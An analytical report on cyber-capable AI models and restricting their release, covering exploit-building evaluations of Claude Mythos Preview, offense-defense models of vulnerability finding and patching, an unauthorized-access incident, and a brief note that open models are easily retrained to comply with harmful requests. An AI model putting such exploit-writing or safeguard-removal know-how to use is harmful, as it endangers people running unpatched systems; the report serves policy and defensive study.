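# Cyberattack risk as a reason to restrict capable AI models

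## The argument for withholding cyber-capable models

Some AI models can now find a security flaw in a program's code and write a working attack that exploits it. Models gain this skill largely as a by-product of getting better at programming, and it also helps them repair the flaws they find. In April 2026 two American developers kept such models from general release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few dozen organizations, most of which build or maintain widely used software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its general model that refuses fewer requests, to security professionals it had vetted (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

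The restriction argument is that a developer should keep a model from general distribution because its release would help attackers more than defenders. Withholding a model limits who can misuse it, but it also lets the developer decide who may use it for anything else, which leaves a powerful capability with a handful of companies and whichever governments they work with. Critics generally accept that attackers can use these models, but they doubt that attackers gain more than defenders do and that withholding keeps the capability out of attackers' hands for long.

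### The life of a flaw

FFmpeg is a free library that many programs use to encode and decode video. In 2003, a programmer introduced a small mistake while adding support for the H.264 video format. Each frame of H.264 video is divided into one or more slices, and FFmpeg's decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The highest number the table can hold is 65,535, which the code uses to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so its slice numbers never get that high. But a frame with 65,536 slices contains one numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a block that does not exist as a real neighbor and writes data outside the memory set aside for it.

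A 2010 rewrite of FFmpeg's code turned an earlier mistake into a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. The flaw stayed in the code for sixteen years, and according to Anthropic, automated testing tools ran the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how the model found it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic reported the flaw, and FFmpeg's maintainers fixed it.

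An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, and many vulnerabilities never lead to one. Carlini and colleagues thought this vulnerability would be hard to turn into anything worse than a crash. The number of vulnerabilities AI discovers is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks they make possible.

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the process of finding and fixing a flaw into six stages: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An attacker can exploit the flaw at any point before the last stage. This report calls a flaw a zero-day until its maker publishes a fix, because a flaw the maker has known about for two months and not repaired is as open to attack as one it has never heard of. Carlini and colleagues instead use the term for a flaw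 nobody had discovered, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero day vulnerability".

A flaw becomes an n-day once its fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. The danger can then rise, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users' machines. For a library like FFmpeg, the gap can be long, because programs that bundle their own copy need their own updates. Some gaps never close, because the maker has retired the product or gone out of business, or because the machine's owner chooses never to install the fix. CERT/CC calls these flaws "forever day" vulnerabilities.

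AI can speed up nearly every step in attacking and defending software, including finding flaws, confirming they are real, fixing them and exploiting them. Who benefits depends largely on which steps it speeds up most, and for whom.

A developer can police how a model is used only while it runs the model itself. People reach a closed model through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor use and close accounts. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall them afterwards. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

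### Four premises

The case for withholding a particular model rests on four claims, and all of them have to be true.

1. The model gives attackers real uplift, meaning that it improves what they could do without it.
2. Defenders cannot match that gain in the period that matters.
3. Restriction keeps the capability from attackers for long enough to make a difference.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost in lost defense and concentrated power.

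How much a model helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is and what they already have. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security firm Aisle, set out the strongest version of the case for restriction in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), although she opposes restriction and her firm has a commercial interest in the question. In this version, the concern is less about elite state hackers, who are already capable, than about everyone less skilled, because a model can put years of accumulated knowledge into a tool that far more people can use.

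The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, replies that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization by traditional means. He adds that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years, and that these haven't revolutionized their operations. NIST, the American standards institute, counts weak security procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities, as well as bugs in code. Many of the weaknesses that Saxe says let attackers into most networks are of this kind, such as exposed administrator pages, missing second login checks, and accounts with more privileges than they need. A model that excels at finding subtle bugs in code is less help in exploiting these weaknesses, at least directly.

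Good evidence for the first premise would be an experiment in which people of similar skill attempt realistic attacks with and without the model. Incidents traced to people who plainly lacked the ability to act alone would also help. Most existing evidence is weaker. The broadest survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but could not establish whether AI had raised the overall scale or severity of attacks. A rise in recorded attacks might reflect better detection. For data and credential theft, the report judged AI's contribution to the trend limited and probably secondary to other causes. It also noted that some attackers would have been unlikely to attempt their attacks without AI, which fits Baloo's version of the worry rather well.

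Those findings date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and Saxe wrote in July. By the end of October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. The disclosures are evidence of greater risk, but they are ambiguous because a disclosure may mean that a defender found the vulnerability before an attacker did.

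The second premise concerns the offense-defense balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines by comparing how much each side must invest to win. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) gathered nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but defenders build the networks under attack and can monitor them. Lohn examined how AI affects each argument and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

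Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view, and theirs is the nearest thing to an official one. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the panel that advised them, though their report does not necessarily represent any government's position and recommends no specific policy. They write that it is uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and that the outcome depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. One of their examples is quality assurance. Attackers can use whatever works, but defenders in critical sectors need tools they can rely on, and no standard method exists for showing that an AI tool is reliable.

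A simple form of the restriction argument has a problem if decisions about access help determine the balance between attackers and defenders. Nobody could then measure the balance first and derive the right access policy from it, because withholding a model also takes it from defenders and so changes the balance.

The second premise depends on whether flaws are found and exploited faster than fixes are made and installed. It gains support if confirmed flaws accumulate faster than software makers can repair them, or if exploits appear within hours of a fix that users take weeks to install. It loses support if repeated AI searches of well-maintained software find fewer and fewer serious flaws. The answer may also differ by defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the almost trivial point that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.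 So the premise could be false for a browser maker with a large security team and true for a hospital running ten-year-old software.

On the third premise, even the companies that restrict access do not claim that doing so gains much time. Anthropic expected capabilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long, possibly to actors with no commitment to safety. OpenAI's earlier post *Trusted access for cyber* predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available. Saxe estimates that open models are only a few months behind closed ones, and *Media Monitor* gives the same rough figure. Both estimates concern general capability, and a model can do well on a broad leaderboard but poorly at writing exploits. The premise therefore depends on the open-weight lag (the time by which the best open model trails the best closed one) in exploit-writing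 specifically.

Access to a restricted model can also leak. The Week's *AI arms race* recounts that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. A leak to one group is more limited than general availability, and Baloo grants that imperfect controls can still slow the spread of a capability and raise its price. Evidence that serious attackers had the model, or an equivalent, within weeks would damage the premise much more.

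Saxe also objects that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. If he is right and the monitoring works, releasing a closed model gives attackers little, and most of the dispute shifts to open-weight models.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it involves two very different harms. The first is weaker defense. Security teams judge a flaw's severity, hunt for intruders and review code with the same skills that attackers use to break in. Baloo compares the present restrictions to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her account mainly delayed defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers often set access by looking at a capability's harmful uses, without systematically asking whether defenders could safely adopt it, and that some organizations go without useful tools as a result.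 Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security.

Giving access to a few dozen well-chosen maintainers could secure much of the defensive gain, because when the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never had the model. But this doesn't protect the code that a company wrote for itself, or its misconfigured servers. A useful measure of how much the delay harmed defense would be the number of serious flaws that excluded defenders find and fix once they get access.

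The other drawback of withholding models is that it can concentrate power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, thinks that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. OpenAI objected in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In June 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, and defenders lost access through a decision in which most of them had no say.

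### Three conclusions

Someone who takes the danger seriously could favor any of three policies, though people tend to conflate them in public debate. The first is permanent withholding, in which only a small group ever gets to use the model. The second is delaying public release to help defenders, often through staged access, which gives selected defenders the model before the public. The third is broad access with monitoring, in which most people can use the model, but the developer verifies those who want its riskiest functions and cuts off those who abuse it.

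Anthropic's stated reasons support a delay. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted users to deploy models of that class safely and at scale, once it had better safeguards. In October 2026 it expanded its verification program for security professionals to three tiers, each with access to its most capable models. The independent developer Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. OpenAI leans toward the third policy, although it too first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group. Saxe wants broad, monitored access to closed models and more open-weight releases. He accepts that open releases would strengthen some attackers out of sight, but he thinks dependence on models under Chinese control would be worse.

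The decision to withhold a model depends heavily on how long attackers would keep their advantage. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain more in the short term if developers release models carelessly, but that defenders will gain more in the long term, when they can use models to fix bugs before new code ships. They cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defense.

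Suppose that forecast is right. Let *b* be the harm that withholding a model prevents in a given month, and *c* the harm it does that month by depriving defenders and concentrating power. Withholding is worthwhile only while *b* is greater than *c*. If attackers' advantage fades, *b* shrinks as defenders install fixes, and it falls close to zero once attackers have an equivalent model from somewhere else. The cost *c* does not shrink in the same way, and may grow as more defenders come to need the tool. At some date the two cross. Before that date a delay can be justified, and after it continued withholding does more harm than good. Permanent withholding would need *b* to stay above *c* indefinitely, and a temporary advantage cannot supply that. (Nor does a temporary advantage guarantee that a delay is worthwhile. If *c* is larger from the first month, broad access is better from the start.)

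Uncertainty about these quantities gives developers some extra reason to wait before publishing weights, because they can release a model later but cannot take back published weights. This reason is weaker for a closed model, because the developer can tighten access if problems emerge.

Anthropic wrote that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while model capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. If each new model exposes new flaws before defenders have dealt with the previous ones, a developer could justify each delay individually and still never release its best model. Whether that happens depends on whether attackers' advantage shrinks from one model to the next, as the flaws that are easiest to find run out.

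## Why attackers' advantage might last or fade

Attackers and defenders are both getting better at finding software flaws, so the size of the attackers' advantage depends on what happens when both improve together. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, written well before current AI models existed, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest more in searching software for flaws, the extra investment favors attackers at first and defenders later.

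They compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because an invader can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but much more than doubles the value. If attacker and defender both double their spending, that can therefore change who wins.

### More searching on both sides

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system contains a fixed number of flaws, *N*. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*. Defenders fix whatever they find, so a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker. If each side's finds are a random draw from the *N* flaws, defenders miss on average a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of what attackers find, which leaves attackers with *A*·(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that only they know about.

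As a made-up example, suppose a program has *N* = 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share *p* of them. On average, attackers then find *N*·*p*·(1 − *p*) flaws that defenders miss. That is 9 flaws when each side finds 10 percent, 25 at 50 percent, 9 again at 90 percent, and about 1 at 99 percent.

When attackers and defenders both search very little for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost everything they discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe connect this case to a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that fixing the flaws defenders find barely reduces the attackers' supply, because attackers rarely rediscover those flaws. If both sides search thoroughly, defenders will already have fixed nearly everything an attacker could find.

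*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post about the implications of Mythos Preview, applies much the same reasoning to AI. People used to search software for flaws only sparsely because the work needed scarce skilled labor, and AI allows a much more thorough search. The post predicts that this will eventually favor defense, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes roll out slowly.

Nobody knows where on this curve a real program sits, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate. Two teams search the same program separately and then compare lists. If each finds 50 flaws and 25 appear on both lists, each team has found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 100. The estimate is too low if the teams use similar tools, because they then tend to find and miss the same flaws.

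### When fixes reach only some machines

After defenders find a flaw, the fix still has to reach each machine, a step the model leaves out. Suppose it reaches only a share *d* of them. A flaw that attackers have found is then closed on a given machine with probability *p*·*d*, because defenders must have found it too and that machine must have installed the fix. The average machine is left with *N*·*p*·(1 − *p*·*d*) flaws that attackers can use.

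| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every machine installs fixes | Usable flaws if 80% of machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

In the last row of the table, defenders have found 99 of the 100 flaws, but attackers can still use 21 on the average machine. Finding the last flaw would only lower that number to 20. In this example, attackers keep their advantage because fixes are installed slowly.

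If fixes reach fewer than half of all machines, the later phase that favors defenders never arrives, and the average machine becomes less safe each time both sides get better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a similar pattern in missile defense. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if attackers and defenders both fire twice as many missiles, twice as many of the attackers' missiles get through. Their more favorable result for software depends on defenders winning wherever they have full coverage, and a published fix doesn't provide full coverage if nobody has installed it.

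The illustration slightly favors defenders because it ignores what attackers learn from fixes. If attackers could turn every published fix into an exploit, the figure in the middle of the table would rise from 30 to 35. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported 2026 case in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The agents first ran code on a victim's machine in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

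The value of *d* varies widely between products. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction V7* found that organizations took about 22 days to reach a given milestone in fixing Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to reach it for Linux and SAP software. Kenna sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, and its figures probably predate AI-written exploits. The contrast is still informative because it concerns how organizations install fixes, which better flaw-finding does not directly change.

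The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the benefit of delaying a model's release. Suppose selected defenders get the model first and find 90 of the 100 flaws, while attackers without it find only 10. If fixes reach 80 percent of machines, the average machine has about 3 usable flaws. Once attackers obtain an equivalent model and also find 90, that number rises to 25. But if defenders use the delay to get fixes onto 95 percent of machines, it rises only to 13. So most of the lasting benefit of a head start comes from installing fixes during it.

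### New flaws, shared finds and fixes that fail

Real software keeps gaining flaws because programmers keep adding code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that tools for finding flaws would seem to favor defenders decisively only if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Developers can use AI to check code before they ship it, but they can also use it to write far more code, which can add flaws faster.

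Cosandal and colleagues model flaws as arriving continuously rather than as a fixed stock. Once a defender finds a flaw, it joins a queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers start exploiting it, and each one attracts others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws, and also more slowly than they clear the repair queue.

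In the starting example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25 and clear the queue at 0.20, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before a fix arrives. Doubling the capability of both sides raises the rate at which the queue clears to 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50 while the crowd's growth rises to 0.55. The average number of exploits per flaw then has no limit, because only a few flaws stay hidden, but for so long and with so many attackers that they raise the average indefinitely.

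This result depends on which rates the example changes. The crowd grows at the rate attackers arrive minus the rate they finish and leave. The example doubles the arrival rate but not the departure rate, although attackers with better tools would presumably finish sooner. If every rate in the model doubled, including the rate at which new flaws appear, the same events would happen twice as fast and the average would still be 34. The example's numbers are also illustrative, not estimated from real attacks. In the paper's alternative model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average cannot grow without limit.

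Despite these objections, the bottleneck can still move. A software maker that uses AI only to write fixes faster may find that slow discovery now limits it, and the reverse can happen too. Under the model, a software maker with a fixed total of discovery and patching speed should balance the rate of discovery against the rate at which the queue shrinks. Repair currently seems to be the tighter constraint. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing, which go from 23,019 finds to 88 published advisories, with 1,006 flaws still awaiting a fix.

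Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently probably overstates the attackers' advantage. If both run similar models on the same code, they may well find the same flaws. If they found all the same flaws and defenders fixed them promptly, attackers would have none to themselves, however hard they searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimized tools might produce more overlap than human researchers do, and concluded that more overlap would favor defenders. This gives critics of restriction an argument, because defenders without the attackers' tools are less likely to find the same flaws first. That argument is weaker where a few maintainers with access can search on everyone's behalf.

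Fixes also have to work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows that repeated testing will eventually close every hole, with probability 1, if the set of possible attacks is finite, each open one keeps some minimum chance of discovery in every round, every repair works, and no later update undoes it. The paper is about attacks on AI systems themselves, such as malicious prompts, but the logic carries over to other software. With 100 holes and at least a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, the paper's formula guarantees 99 percent confidence of having closed them all only after 185 rounds.

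Defenders will eventually fix any particular vulnerability, but if new ones keep appearing, there may always be one open, and an attacker needs only one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that bug fixes sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities, so using AI to write fixes faster helps only if someone can check them.

### Why the two sides may not improve equally

So far the illustration has mostly assumed that attackers and defenders are equally skilled. Lohn's review of the literature collects reasons to think that either side may be more skilled. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by six orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to measure the balance by comparing what each side spends. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI shifts the current balance, which is also the question that matters for restriction.

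Some of the best arguments for defenders in Lohn's list concern what happens after a break-in. An attacker usually has to get through several layers of protection, which gives defenders time to look for intruders. An organization with good backups can recover even if the attack succeeds. Counting usable flaws therefore exaggerates the danger to a well-run network. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four Windows zero-days, and an attacker who needs four flaws is much easier to stop than one who needs only one.

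Attackers' freedom to choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose seems to be an especially important advantage. An attacker who cannot get into one company can try the next. Defenders also have more bureaucracy to work through.

A summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, lists two conditions for a defensive advantage. AI must reliably do the tasks that currently overwhelm defenders, and defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of new flaws and attack methods. If both hold, AI could help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can delay and obstruct an intruder. CSET says this outcome is far from guaranteed.

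Withers (2025) is more worried. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, he says he thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, by letting them respond to attacks in real time and at scale, but he gives three reasons this could change.

The cost of running the best models might help attackers keep their advantage. Older security tools were cheap to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. If the best results now require a lot of computing, a defender may be unable to afford a thorough search of everything it runs, while an attacker can afford to search one promising part. This is less of a problem for shared software, which its maintainers can search once for everyone.

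Another of Withers's reasons is full automation. Sophisticated attacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, and he says this partly explains why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that could run an entire operation would remove that limit. His last reason is that defenders need reliable tools more than attackers do, which Bengio and colleagues also noted.

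None of these three trends is certain to continue, because computing gets cheaper and defenders can automate too. But the trends do suggest that giving attackers and defenders the same model would not necessarily benefit them equally.

### Who has the people, the computers and the code

Saxe thinks the inequality favors defenders. He argues that they far outnumber attackers and have far more of the specialized chips that run AI models. They also control the software under attack, so they can examine it with AI before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the release. He also thinks defenders are already losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

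The argument about control is the strongest of these. In the illustration, checking code before release leaves fewer flaws for attackers to search for, which lowers every figure in the table. In one real case, Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before release.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone cite that example too, but treat Google as unrepresentative. They distinguish companies that can and will invest in defense from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late or never. These organizations do not control most of the software they run. Defenders collectively own more chips than attackers, but this does not help trailing-edge organizations much because most of those chips belong to others.

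The paper also disputes that defenders have enough motivation. In a British government survey it cites, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Many companies increase their spending only after an attack, partly because a company rarely pays the full cost of a breach. Much of that cost falls on customers whose data the attackers steal.

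Ignoring security may have been a reasonable bet. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies have far outnumbered the skilled people available to attack them. Programmers can earn a comfortable living legally, and those who turn to crime risk arrest. An organization with poor defenses could therefore go years without being attacked.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI could end the protection that small targets get from the cost of attacking them. A criminal looking for profit will attack when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of working. The expected return is $200, so an attempt that takes $2,000 worth of skilled labor isn't worth making. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, it becomes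 worth repeating against thousands of similar firms. The agent doesn't need to be an expert hacker, because the attacks are profitable on average even if 99 in 100 fail.

Saxe and the trailing-edge paper can both be right, because an average doesn't show how defenders differ. In the illustration, suppose that the 80 percent who install fixes are always the same organizations, and that the other 20 percent never install any. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, attackers can use about 1 flaw against an organization in the first group and all 99 they found against one in the second. The average is still 21, but no organization faces 21 usable flaws. An attacker who can choose targets will choose organizations that never install fixes.

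A machine that has missed years of updates is already open to attackers using old, published exploits. A model that discovers new flaws adds little to what they can do to it, which weakens the case for restriction. The case is stronger if the model makes attacks cheap enough to be worth attempting. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a shortage of skilled labor has been protecting the organizations that run these machines. Murphy and Stone argue plausibly that it has, but they infer this mostly from the number of vulnerable companies and the economics of crime. A sharp rise in tailored attacks on small, unprofitable targets would be much better evidence.

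### What defenders could change

A defender could reply that the share of slow-patching organizations need not stay at 20 percent. Software that installs its own updates gets patched even if its owner has no policy or security team. This directly raises *d*, and is likely to work best for phones, browsers and ordinary office computers. It works less well for a factory controller or a medical device, where the owner may want to test each update first because a faulty one could stop the machine. That testing is sensible, but attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw during the weeks it takes.

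When a company uses an email service hosted by a large provider instead of running its own server, the provider installs security fixes, usually for all its customers at about the same time. Small organizations then get some of the protection that a leading technology company buys for itself. Murphy and Stone accept this, but reply that customers often still have enough custom software and infrastructure to need separate investment. Hosting also means that one breach of the provider could expose many organizations. CSET raises a similar concern about AI systems, which could gather too much information or control into one high-risk target.

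A more ambitious defense is to remove whole classes of flaws. A memory-safe programming language, such as Rust, normally checks that each access to memory stays within bounds. If FFmpeg had been written in such a language, the video frame that triggered its flaw might still have crashed the program, but it could not have overwritten other data. Translating old code by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have proposed using AI to automate it. In the illustration, a rewrite that removed 70 of the 100 flaws would cut the number still unfixed after a perfect search from 20 to 6, even if nobody installed fixes any faster.

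The rewritten program still has to be installed, so it helps least on machines that are hard to update. It also does nothing about mistakes in a program's logic, stolen passwords or careless settings. Saxe's own priorities for defenders mostly address problems like these, and include retiring software with known flaws and dividing up networks so that one break-in does not expose everything. Dividing up networks helps protect even a machine that can never be updated again, because its owner can at least cut it off from the internet.

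## How Claude Mythos Preview was withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders some of the time they needed to divide up their networks and install fixes on thousands of machines.

### What Anthropic's tests found

Carlini and colleagues had spent about a month testing the model on real software. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, told the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and experiment. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. In those runs, the model found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

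Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn a flaw into the building blocks of an attack, such as a way to read memory that should be off limits, and then combine those blocks into a complete exploit. Even when a fix was public, this work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. Mythos Preview built one such exploit for Linux in under a day, for less than $2,000.

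Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, left it overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning. This is close to the evidence required to support the first premise, but it's an anecdote from the company that makes the model, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical amateurs.

The clearest comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. But the target was a stripped-down copy of one browser process without the sandbox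 that normally confines a web page's code, so these exploits alone would not have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview produced roughly ninety times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, but the two models were much closer at making programs crash. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 caused one crash at grade 3 and none above it.

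Results from two academic benchmarks released soon afterwards support the same conclusion. ExploitBench gives a model the fix for each of 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and asks it to build an exploit with V8's sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of them, and no other model did so even once with the same tooling. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, but its standard test switches protections off and allows two hours per attempt. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), ExploitGym's creators think only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow such an attack, which would make 157 a bit over a quarter of the possible total. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

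Epoch AI, a research organization, combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains that the cyber skills of today's models follow a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected jump. The dispute makes only a limited difference to the argument for restriction, because even on Epoch AI's central estimate the best models would have reached the same level by about November 2026, so withholding this one could gain only months.

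### A network with nobody defending it

Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could carry out a long series of steps by itself. The test used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

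The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version finished the same network in 6 of 10 runs. The new version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier version had never finished it. With only ten runs per version, the increase from three to six completed runs on the first network could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

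OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, as often as an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Some people concluded that Anthropic had withheld a model no better than one its competitor had released. Epoch AI replies that the earlier version was internal and that the selected organizations received the stronger version. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were also too easy to show a difference between them.

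Both simulations leave out obstacles that a real attacker could face. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, there is little defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm at step 5 might lead someone to disconnect the machine, which would prevent the other 27 steps. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Many organizations that are slow to patch their software have small, weakly defended networks.

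### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic launched its access program, Project Glasswing, with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text, each roughly a word or less) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and promised a public report within 90 days. The program later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but most people who defend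 software still had no access.

Anthropic expected any advantage for attackers to be temporary, and it planned to let the makers of the most important software start fixing their products before other developers had similar models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The plan also depended on limiting access to those Anthropic had chosen. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that three weeks after the launch, Anthropic had not publicly explained how outsiders had reached the model through a contractor, or whether they had obtained anything important.

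Some observers suspected a marketing exercise. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to 2019, when OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous and then released successors to great enthusiasm. The article said that Anthropic's caution might be justified, but that there were "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so the British institute's results deserve more weight than Anthropic's own. The institute's results also showed a large improvement.

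### Where the fixes got stuck

By May 22, about 50 participants had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. The participants mostly keep the details private. Anthropic has also searched open-source software itself, and it publishes counts for each stage of that work. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the May figures for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones on a public dashboard.

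| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

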